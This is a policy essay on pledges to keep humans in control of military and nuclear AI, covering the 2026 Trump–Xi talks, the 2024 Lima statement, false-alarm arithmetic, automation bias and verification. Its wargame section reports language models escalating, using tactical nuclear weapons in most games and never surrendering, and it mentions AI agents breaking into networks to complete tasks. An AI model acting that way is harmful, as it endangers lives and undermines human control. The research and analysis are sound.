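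### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

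VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Timothy Frudd of The Epoch Times asked the White House about it and had received no reply when his article appeared (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

The Chinese account is more general. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This presumably includes military AI, so Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they do not confirm that Xi made a specific promise about military decisions.

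Xi had already said much the same at the White House in September, when he told Trump that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control and make it serve people's well-being, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*. The public evidence does not show whether Bessent took a familiar Chinese statement and described its military meaning more precisely than Xi did, or whether Xi said more in private than China published.

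Vaddi's test for arms-control diplomacy with China was whether the same sentence appeared in both countries' readouts. The Lima statement passed this test, but the Shenzhen agreement on military AI does not. If Bessent is right, Xi has accepted something broader than the Lima sentence, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. That would be a notable change for China, which left the sentence on military AI out of its Lima readout. The size of the change is a reason to want a Chinese text before relying on Bessent's claim.

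Bessent's wording is also loose. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably satisfy the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is involved in the attack without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

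Trump was even vaguer. In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. After Shenzhen he announced "joint guardrails" without explaining them, and told a Fox News reporter he would accept "reasonable" regulation as long as it did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent saw no conflict between competing over AI and keeping people in charge of military operations.

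### Did the November exchange take place?

The fact sheet's "next exchange" could refer to either of two meetings. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI dangers and how to communicate during incidents. According to the Korea Times, however, the phrase probably meant the meeting between the presidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the exchange happened on time if their conversation counts. English-language coverage does not appear to describe a separate session where officials compared tests, defined an incident or agreed who would answer the line. The officials may have met quietly, or China may have announced a meeting only in Chinese. There is better evidence that the presidents talked about AI than that the dialogue has begun the technical work Bessent described.

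### The reported contacts with Russia

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the Russian website Pravda.Ru reported that the United States, China and Russia were seeking an agreement to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. It credited the South China Morning Post but named no article, official or draft text. That newspaper had wrongly predicted a pledge on nuclear weapons and AI before the Woodside summit of 2023. It may have had good sources both times, but its earlier mistake is a reason for caution.

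Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met on 19 November and issued a joint declaration that did not mention AI. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The other points concerned UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, according to Ozimek (2026), *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. All three governments published the text, with few differences beyond the order of the names.

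The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the promise of nuclear talks has no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. The nuclear dialogue could take up human control later. But if diplomats did negotiate a sentence on human control before the summit, they failed to get it into even this undemanding declaration.

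In an interview reported in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but he announced no result.

### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, experts from the unofficial US-Chinese dialogue led by Brookings and Tsinghua University, have offered more precise ideas for the military side than either government. Edelman, another participant, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on such issues.

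Both proposals would bar AI agents from starting a cyberattack on nuclear command systems unless a person gave the order. An agent told to collect intelligence might otherwise find a route into a warning network and break in to carry out its task. The country that owned the network could not tell whether an officer had ordered the intrusion, and might fear that a strike was coming.

The rule would still let governments order such an attack, so it would prevent accidents more than deliberate sabotage. Governments would also find it hard to prove whether a person had given the order. Still, a state that wants control over its own operations gives up little by accepting the rule.

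The proposals also include a shared definition of human control, which officials could use to settle whether Bessent's "involved" means approving each attack, supervising a system that selects targets or only switching it on. The third idea, a military hotline, would help defence officials explain an intrusion within minutes if the civilian AI channel was too slow or reached the wrong people. The two armed forces' planned memorandum might provide such a line, but neither government has linked the memorandum to AI.

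### Did the 2024 pledge lead to this?

Sullivan had wanted the Lima statement to be a beginning. A dialogue followed 18 months later, under another American president, but the timing does not show that the statement caused it.

The best evidence for a connection is the shared wording. War on the Rocks notes that Xi's statement in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control "echoes" the Lima sentence. But Xi was talking about control of AI itself, whereas the Lima sentence covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had also applied the idea to weapons more generally in its November 2025 white paper, so Xi could easily have used the phrase without having Lima in mind.

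In their reported remarks, Trump, Xi and Bessent do not credit the 2024 statement with leading to the dialogue. Trump's officials had little reason to praise Biden's diplomacy, so their silence is only weak evidence against a link. The American team also changed, with Treasury leading it in 2026. The National Security Council and the State Department had led it in 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Even the 2024 AI talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

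Trade diplomacy is a better explanation for the dialogue. Bessent and He already had a regular forum, and the Chinese commerce ministry placed the first AI session inside it. Beijing also wanted good relations with Trump for commercial reasons, including the hope of slowing American chip controls, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes. These trade interests explain the setting and much of the timing, but they do not fully explain why the two governments chose AI, since they could have kept talking about tariffs and soybeans.

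Fear of what AI might do partly explains the dialogue. China had confirmed the talks two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started them, but it probably influenced the incident channel. Bessent brought up uncontrollable agents when he described the channel, and in the same interview he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack. War on the Rocks also reports that in the spring, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. If officials took that episode seriously, they had a military reason to talk about AI before the summer.

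Washington and Beijing would therefore probably have started the dialogue even without the Lima statement. But the statement may have made it easier for Xi to speak of human control in 2026, because China had already accepted the idea with the United States without obvious harm. If China confirmed Bessent's military agreement in writing, that agreement would be the most direct extension of the Lima pledge.

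The Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, argues in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, define thresholds and authorise further steps. Unlike the Lima statement, the 2026 agreement at least provides for further meetings.

The events of 19 November are the strongest evidence that the nuclear pledge did not lead to wider cooperation. Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI, then met Putin and agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risk. Trump and Xi could have linked the two subjects by repeating the Lima sentence, which both their governments had already accepted. Russia had called such language unnecessary at the NPT conference and may have objected again, but there is no public sign that Washington or Beijing tried to include it.

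## What a promise of human control commits a state to

The human-control pledges differ mainly in which steps towards a nuclear launch they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France also promised to keep people involved in the actions that inform and carry out that decision. Britain's separate pledge is about political control, which presumably means the prime minister makes the final decision.

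An extreme case shows why a promise's scope matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines software that handles everything from the first sensor reading to a confident recommendation, leaving the leader as the only person in the chain. The essay concludes that this would technically satisfy the American, British, French and Chinese promises, but calls it "hardly reassuring" because the leader would have nothing else to go on. The essay is right that the system would satisfy the Lima sentence, and probably right about the British pledge. But the system seems to fall short of the US posture review and the three-power joint paper, because judging a warning is critical to informing a president, and no person would do it.

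### Four uses of AI under each wording

Software could judge whether an attack is under way and write the assessment that reaches the leader. It could also rank the possible strikes. A leader could set conditions in advance under which software would retaliate without a further order. Or software could handle most of the decision process and leave a person to confirm the result after seeing only the software's conclusion.

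No government has publicly worked through these cases, so the answers below follow from the wording alone. The last row covers the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, which is a demand on nuclear-armed states rather than a pledge by them.

| Text | What people must control | AI-written warning assessment | AI-ranked strike options | Software retaliates on conditions set in advance | A human who only confirms |
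|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable: a leader decided, but earlier | Allowed |
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Only with a person in the loop | Only with a person in the loop | Ruled out | Allowed |
| French, British and US joint paper, 2022 | The same kind of actions, with "control and involvement" | Only with human control and involvement | Only with human control and involvement | Ruled out | Doubtful |
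| British AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of the weapons "at all times" | Allowed | Allowed | Probably ruled out | Allowed if the prime minister confirms |
| UN resolution, 2025 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | Only under human control and oversight | Only under human control and oversight | Ruled out on a natural reading | Doubtful |

The joint paper is slightly stricter than the posture review because it calls for human control. An officer who approves whatever appears on a screen is in the loop and involved, but has little control. The United States adopted both texts within three months, so it probably saw no difference between them.

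How the promise applies to warnings and strike options depends largely on the word "critical", and Su and colleagues point out that states have yet to specify which actions it covers. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Monitoring clearly informs the president's decision. Planning is harder to place, because military commands choose the targets and the defence secretary approves the plans long before a crisis. If software ranks the targets in a plan and the president picks that plan a year later, the software has influenced the choice. But officers have had months to check the ranking, which makes this use much safer than ranking targets while missiles are in the air.

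Intelligence reports are even further from the launch decision. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. Such a rule would give the promise about "informing" some practical meaning, since people can't control an input they don't know exists.

None of the pledges on AI forbids a state from delegating retaliation to people in advance, because people rather than software would carry out the instructions. A British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, who would open them if an attack had destroyed the government. The letters may tell a commander to retaliate, hold back or use his own judgement. This arrangement stretches the idea of political control "at all times", since the prime minister may be dead when the letters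 are opened.

A defender of automated retaliation could make a similar argument about software, that the leader made the decision when he set the conditions and the machine only carries it out. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts this kind of advance control for some conventional weapons. The Lima sentence does not clearly exclude it for nuclear weapons. The American posture review and the joint paper clearly exclude it, because they also cover the execution of the decision. So does the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which calls for positive human action in that execution.

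Most diplomatic discussion of humans who only confirm a machine's recommendation has taken place in talks on conventional autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, states think operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, room to exercise judgement, and the ability to interrupt or switch off the system. A president who sees only a recommendation lacks that information. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers phrases like this to "in the loop", even if they aren't firmly defined, because they direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

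Support for human control can be conditional. In December 2024 Col. Gen. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, his reason was that even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks had not been fully studied. This objection is technical, and better software could remove it.

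### An illustrative false-alarm calculation

The difference between a careful reviewer and a passive one can be put in numbers. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real warning system. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in a given period is 1 in 100,000. The warning software detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods when there is no attack. That sounds like an excellent system, but the probability that an alarm is real is

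(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The reason is easier to see with whole numbers. In ten million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the software would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the quiet periods, so the real alarms would be heavily outnumbered.

Now add a person who reviews each alarm before it reaches the leader, and assume generously that this person never rejects a real one.

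| Reviewer | Real alarms passed on | False alarms passed on | Chance that an alarm passed on is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Endorses 90% of false alarms | 99 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| Endorses 10% of false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Endorses 1% of false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |

A reviewer who endorses 90% of the software's false alarms barely improves on the software alone. If the reviewer endorses only 10% of them, an alarm that reaches the leader is about nine times as likely to be real as it would be without a reviewer. A government could describe either reviewer as a human in the loop. Even with the better reviewer, ten of every eleven alarms that reach the leader are false. A reviewer would have to reject 99% of false alarms for those that reach the leader to have an even chance of being real.

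The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If the two countries were already close to war and the chance of an attack in the period were 1 in 100, the same alarm would be right about 91% of the time. Whether to believe the alarm therefore depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Sensors cannot measure that likelihood, so leaders have to make a political judgement about the adversary, and a leader who overestimates it will trust false alarms too much.

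A second sensor can help more than a second opinion. A second system with the same error rates but unrelated failures would confirm only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm from both would be real about 91% of the time. These figures hold only if the failures are unrelated. In November 1979, one training tape produced all the signs of an attack at once. If software combines the data before anyone sees them, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether two independent sources agreed or the same mistake was counted twice.

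Companies that sell prediction software tend to advertise a simpler number, the share of predictions that were correct. The New Republic reports that a product from Rhombus, a contractor for the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right, or 78%. The article does not give the basis for the figure. Even if it is accurate, it is little help in judging how well the software would work for nuclear warning. A program that predicted every morning that nobody would launch a missile at the United States would be right almost every time, but it would be useless because it would miss any attack.

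### Do people overrule the machine?

The best-known reviewer in nuclear history is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when the Oko system reported American missiles in September 1983. He judged the warning false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. The system did not take this into account, and a reviewer's purpose is to supply such knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists considers a refusal like Petrov's hard and rare.

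Other crews have acted on the machine's assessment. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A president might have only a few minutes more to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack.

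Single cases cannot show how common such deference is, so researchers have run experiments. The largest on a security task is probably Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. How far participants deferred also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described.

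This supports training reviewers in how AI fails, since a little familiarity appears to be worse than a lot. The participants, though, were members of the public, and their answers had no consequences. Warning officers train for years and work under supervision, which might make them more sceptical. But they would also face time pressure and fear that an online experiment cannot reproduce, which tend to make people rely more on technology. There seems to be no public experiment in which serving officers review nuclear warnings written by AI.

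People can also be biased against AI. The Federation warns that those who distrust it may ignore a useful analysis, and a reviewer who rejected real alarms would be dangerous too. The example above leaves out this risk because it generously assumes that reviewers never reject a real alarm. A reviewer told to be more suspicious will probably reject some true warnings along with the false ones.

Small design choices may matter as much as the reviewer's character. The Federation contrasts two alerts that could describe the same satellite image: a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected". The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that software can complicate the idea of human control when it sorts and filters what decision-makers see. Officers who rely on software for years may also lose the skill to work without it.

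A government could therefore turn a careful reviewer into a passive one without noticing. It might shorten the review time, change the display or cut training, and after each change it could still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

### Language models in crisis games

If software also ranks the options, its tendencies matter. Several research teams have studied these tendencies by having large language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run a simulation of eight countries. The starting scenarios included an invasion, a cyberattack and a calm situation. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

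That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. The models and the people broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them considerably. The simulated teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A staff officer who used such a model to predict an adversary's response might therefore get the same answer for a cautious adversary as for a reckless one.

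For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or fully gave in to an opponent, however badly it was losing. When threatened, they escalated more often than they complied.

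The 95% figure refers to 20 of 21 games, all built on one researcher's design, so it is not an estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. The models played only each other, with no human players for comparison. Humans under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons more freely than real leaders do, because nobody dies in a game. A model that has to play a leader in a contest may imitate the leaders in the strategy books and thrillers it learned from. The models are also older than the best ones available by late 2026, and the armed forces would probably train and instruct their own versions differently.

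Simulated games also don't test the arrangement described in the pledges. In Payne's games a model made the choice itself, whereas every government that has made a pledge says a person would. To learn how a model's advice affects a person's decision, researchers would have to have experienced officials play the leader and vary the advice they receive. Even then, the researchers could not reproduce the fear or responsibility of a real decision.

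The games do show that a general-purpose model can produce fluent arguments for using nuclear weapons, and that developers cannot assume it has absorbed the human reluctance to use them. That is a reason to worry about letting such a model rank the options a president chooses from, which the Lima sentence would allow.

### The case for leaving the promise vague

Governments have reasons to avoid a more exact promise, one of which is that vagueness helps rivals agree. China accepted the short Lima sentence after declining to sign the broader promise in Seoul. Su and colleagues note that one country may take human control to mean a human "in the loop", whose approval is necessary, while another may mean a human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can step in. Jiang calls for a shared definition, but if Biden and Xi had needed to settle that difference first, they would probably not have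 agreed on a sentence in Lima.

Loose wording also lasts longer. A list of forbidden software written in 2022 would hardly have covered today's AI agents, and a strict ban could have ruled out even a program that only detects broken sensors.

The other argument is that disclosing details could weaken deterrence. Pollard told Parliament in May 2025 that giving further details about AI in Britain's strategic systems would prejudice the capability. He repeated the pledge of human control in March 2026, when a member asked about safeguards for the submarines. The concern is reasonable. If a government announced that two officers at a particular site must confirm every warning, an enemy would know which site to destroy and whose voices to fake. If it promised that it could not retaliate without a living president, an enemy might see more reason to kill the president first.

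Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of automation can strengthen a threat. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and members of the public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated system would carry them out, because the leader could no longer back down. They were judging a hypothetical case, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that such systems would be extremely dangerous. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, delegating launch to AI in advance might temporarily bolster deterrence, but the risk of accidental or mistaken nuclear use is far too great.

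A state gains from uncertainty about automated retaliation only if its rival takes the possibility seriously, but the pledge is supposed to persuade the rival that there is nothing to fear. The Federation expects governments to assume the worst about each other's automation anyway. Critics cited by Su and colleagues say such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them.

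Secrecy is a good reason to withhold procedures but a poor reason to leave the scope of a promise unclear. A government can say that a person must judge every warning and still keep secret who that person is, where they work and what they look at. The United States, Britain and France have already promised human control over the actions that inform a decision, and there is no sign that this weakened their deterrence. China and the United States could extend the Lima sentence in the same way without publishing anything about their command systems.

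Vague diplomatic promises would also be less worrying if governments had precise internal rules. The Federation recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, all of which a state could keep secret. But the US government still lacked agreed guidance in 2025, and it may have been vague in public partly because it had not decided what its promise required.

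## Whether a human-control pledge can be checked

Even when a pledge is precise, rival governments need a way to check that it is being kept. Treaty inspectors could check compliance for missiles because missiles are large, easy to count and slow to build. A satellite can photograph a new silo while workers are still digging it. Until 2020, inspectors under the New START treaty, which has since expired, could also visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. To cheat, a government would have had to hide whole missiles and their crews, and a few hidden missiles would hardly have mattered between such large forces.

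If Russia let American inspectors into a command bunker, they might confirm that an officer must approve each launch order before a computer sends it. But the operators could keep another version of the program, without the approval step, on a drive in the next building, where satellites couldn't detect it, and install it an hour after the inspectors left. The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and compare it on their next visit, but this would only check that one computer on the dates of the two visits.

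The program also wouldn't show whether the officer is a careful or passive reviewer. If the program uses machine learning, it may be hard to tell how it reached its conclusions, the "black box" problem that Su and colleagues describe. The inspectors would have to test it at length, and they would learn too much from the tests. If they learned which missile tracks the software discards as false alarms, their own country could design a missile that produces such a track.

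### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Arms control has long faced the same difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a deal must let the monitoring state see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two states go on arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

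Coe and Vaynman's hardest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself, and the United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect himself, not to hide weapons. A neutral monitor that reported only whether a state was complying would in principle avoid this security risk, but Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust one.

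Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

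States can also do without inspections if they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The same governments never agreed to limit military aircraft, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Coe and Vaynman give a formal condition for such deals. Leaving out the cost of cheating, which they assume is fairly small, it is

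[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. G is the cheat's gain from success compared with the punishment for getting caught.

These illustrative figures assume the rival has an even chance of detecting an attempt (τ = 0.5). If cheating is slow (λ = 0.1), like building a battleship, the deal survives even when the gain is 5.5 times the reward. If cheating is quick (λ = 0.9), the deal survives only when the gain is no more than about 1.06 times the reward. Detection therefore does little to deter a cheat who usually finishes before anyone notices.

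Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships. Software inside a nuclear network is probably even harder to limit. Their model assumes that successful cheating becomes known at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. But a government that quietly replaced its warning officers with software would have little reason to announce it, and its rival might never find out. The expected loss from breaking the promise would then shrink towards zero, and the promise would hold only if breaking it brought no gain.

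Perry World House thinks people overstate the problem of speed, because armed forces absorb new technology over years rather than months. Retraining crews and rewriting procedures would also leave more traces for spies to find than copying a file. This argument is fair for new systems but weaker for those already in service, where someone might be able to remove an approval step just by changing settings.

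### The detargeting agreements

In the 1990s the nuclear powers made a similar promise about another computer setting, the target stored in a missile's guidance system. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in January 1994 that their strategic missiles would have no targets by 30 May. The two countries would then no longer run their forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994). Britain and Russia made a similar agreement that February.

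Once detargeted, three of the four American missile types held no targeting data, according to *Mutual Detargeting*, a fact page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so the Air Force aimed it at the open ocean. FAS estimates that either side could restore its targets in seconds to minutes. The Moscow Times' *Strategic detargeting a very small comfort* said the Minuteman would take longer, but that outside observers had no chance to confirm the new settings. Any confirmation would also have soon been out of date.

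Russian analysts had raised both objections before the deadline, according to The Moscow Times' *Nukes without targets*. Defenders of detargeting replied that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a city or a base. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command then at the Brookings Institution, disputed even that. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports his claim that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its previous target. If he was right, Russia's part of the agreement gave Americans almost no protection.

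Detargeting also did nothing to prevent a deliberate launch on a false warning, because the crews would have restored the targets first. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), Podvig still described a launch after a false alarm as a serious risk of the two arsenals.

In March 1997 Anthony Lake, Clinton's nominee to run the CIA, nonetheless told senators that the detargeting agreement had very significantly reduced the possibility of an accidental Russian launch. In *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, presented to a House subcommittee two days later, Waller (1997) challenged the administration's claims that no missiles were aimed at the United States. An unverifiable promise can do some harm if leaders treat it as a fact and stop worrying about the danger.

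China took longer to persuade. It wanted detargeting tied to an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and an attempt to reach an agreement before President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in October 1997 failed over this demand, according to FAS (1998). At their Beijing summit in June 1998, Clinton and Jiang announced that they would not target strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control at each other", in the wording of the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton said he had not changed his position on first use.

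He also said the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. Ten days later the Pentagon said it understood that nobody had yet worked out any details. It added, in a briefing excerpted in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had nothing to change.

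At the same summit, the two governments agreed on visits to confirm that American high-technology exports were where Chinese buyers said they were. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, called this a verification procedure but mentioned none for the missiles. When a reporter asked what "under their respective control" meant, he said it covered all missiles under American control and declined to be more specific.

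The agreements were useful mainly as political signals. Jiang said the 1998 promise showed that the two countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. China also dropped its no-first-use condition to get the promise. But neither agreement limited what the missiles could do, and nobody outside the two commands could tell whether the targets had been kept out of the computers.

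### What could replace inspection

Governments and researchers have suggested several weaker checks. The simplest are published doctrine and law. They prove that a government has publicly instructed its officials, which makes it embarrassing to do the opposite. But a secret order can make exceptions to a public rule. Blair (2014) reports that successive American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons, under terms that were top secret at the time. He draws on declassified documents that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained.

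A law is better evidence in a country where legislators and journalists can expose a breach. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside for this reason. Beijing can therefore probably learn more from the American statute on human action in launch orders than Washington can from a Chinese white paper. Americans may resent that imbalance and ask China for more.

A government could also certify its own systems. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes common American rules for reviewing nuclear AI. Reviewers would test how often a system invents false information, watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on it. Without such a review, a president may not know whether people really control the system, or whether the country is keeping its promise.

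A rival would learn much less, because the reviewers work for the government they are reviewing. That government could certify one version and install another, or exempt an urgent project. It could publish the questions its reviewers ask without the answers, which would show that it takes the problem seriously with little risk to its security.

Exchanges on testing would go further, because officials would have to explain their methods to informed critics. Perry World House points out that testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments can refer to them without revealing a classified programme. An American officer might describe how Strategic Command measures whether crews trust a warning too readily, and a Chinese officer might describe a different method. Each would learn whether the other side had thought about the problem, but not whether it had run the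 test on its real system or acted on a bad result.

Observed exercises have a precedent. In October 1997 Gen. Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, visited Russia's missile forces. He and their commander, Vladimir Yakovlev, agreed to exchange officers who would observe each other's nuclear command procedures, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russian Missile Commanders Agree to New Transparency Measures* (1997). The Russians showed Habiger their command centres from the national level down. When he asked how guards at one base would respond to an incident, a Russian general had them demonstrate, and they issued ammunition and brought out an armoured vehicle. Habiger said he was impressed by what he saw "at that one base", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes*.

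An exercise of this kind could show that a crew can judge a warning without deferring to software, but not that it does so when no observers are present. Unexpected questions like Habiger's make a performance harder to stage, but observers would also learn how quickly the crew reacts, which would help an attacker.

A state may learn more by watching exercises that its rival has not invited it to observe. In 1997 Blair told Congress that the United States had seen Russian forces practise launch on warning many times, according to Brookings' *Russian nuclear policy and the status of detargeting*. Intelligence agencies could look for drills in which orders follow warnings too quickly for a person to have checked them. This would catch only a fairly careless violator, but it requires no access to the rival's software.

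The last proposal is to physically separate launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI. Pravda.Ru describes a design in which intelligence reaches command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let data flow in one direction. A human operator would have to handle the intelligence on the way, and launching would require two mechanical keys. Pravda.Ru's report is thinly sourced, but the idea is sensible because an inspector can examine a switch or a cable more easily than a program.

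If inspectors could trace every connection, they could confirm that an AI separated from the launch system cannot send a launch order by itself. But they would probably see only the connections their hosts showed them, and a hidden radio link or second cable would defeat the check. Tracing the wiring would also show inspectors where to cut it. Separation would not stop the AI from giving bad advice either. A data diode, which passes data in only one direction, could work as designed and still carry a mistaken warning into the command centre, where the officers with the keys may believe it.

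Removing warheads from missiles would be easier to check than a pledge of human control. In May 1997 Yeltsin announced that Russia would take the warheads off missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he had meant only that the missiles would no longer be aimed at those countries. Nunn and Blair (1997), in *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, argued that Russia and the United States should do what Yeltsin had first announced, and remove warheads in a way the other could verify. No software can quickly launch a warhead that is in a storage building. But a government that expected an attack would hurry to put its warheads back, and its rival might take that as preparation for a strike. This makes the proposal much more demanding than a promise about AI, and it would also affect forces that don't use AI.

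### When breaking the pledge would pay

None of these checks would expose a determined cheat, but the pledge can still have value. A government that let software launch its missiles could start a nuclear war by mistake and bring retaliation on its own cities, so it has a reason to keep people in charge whatever its rival does. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G is zero or negative, so the pledge holds even without monitoring.

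This reply makes the promise believable but also makes it sound unnecessary. The promise is still useful if a rival is mistaken about the facts, for example if Chinese planners believe that Washington is automating its launch decisions. An American denial that fits American interests might persuade them, especially if Washington adds some of the checks above.

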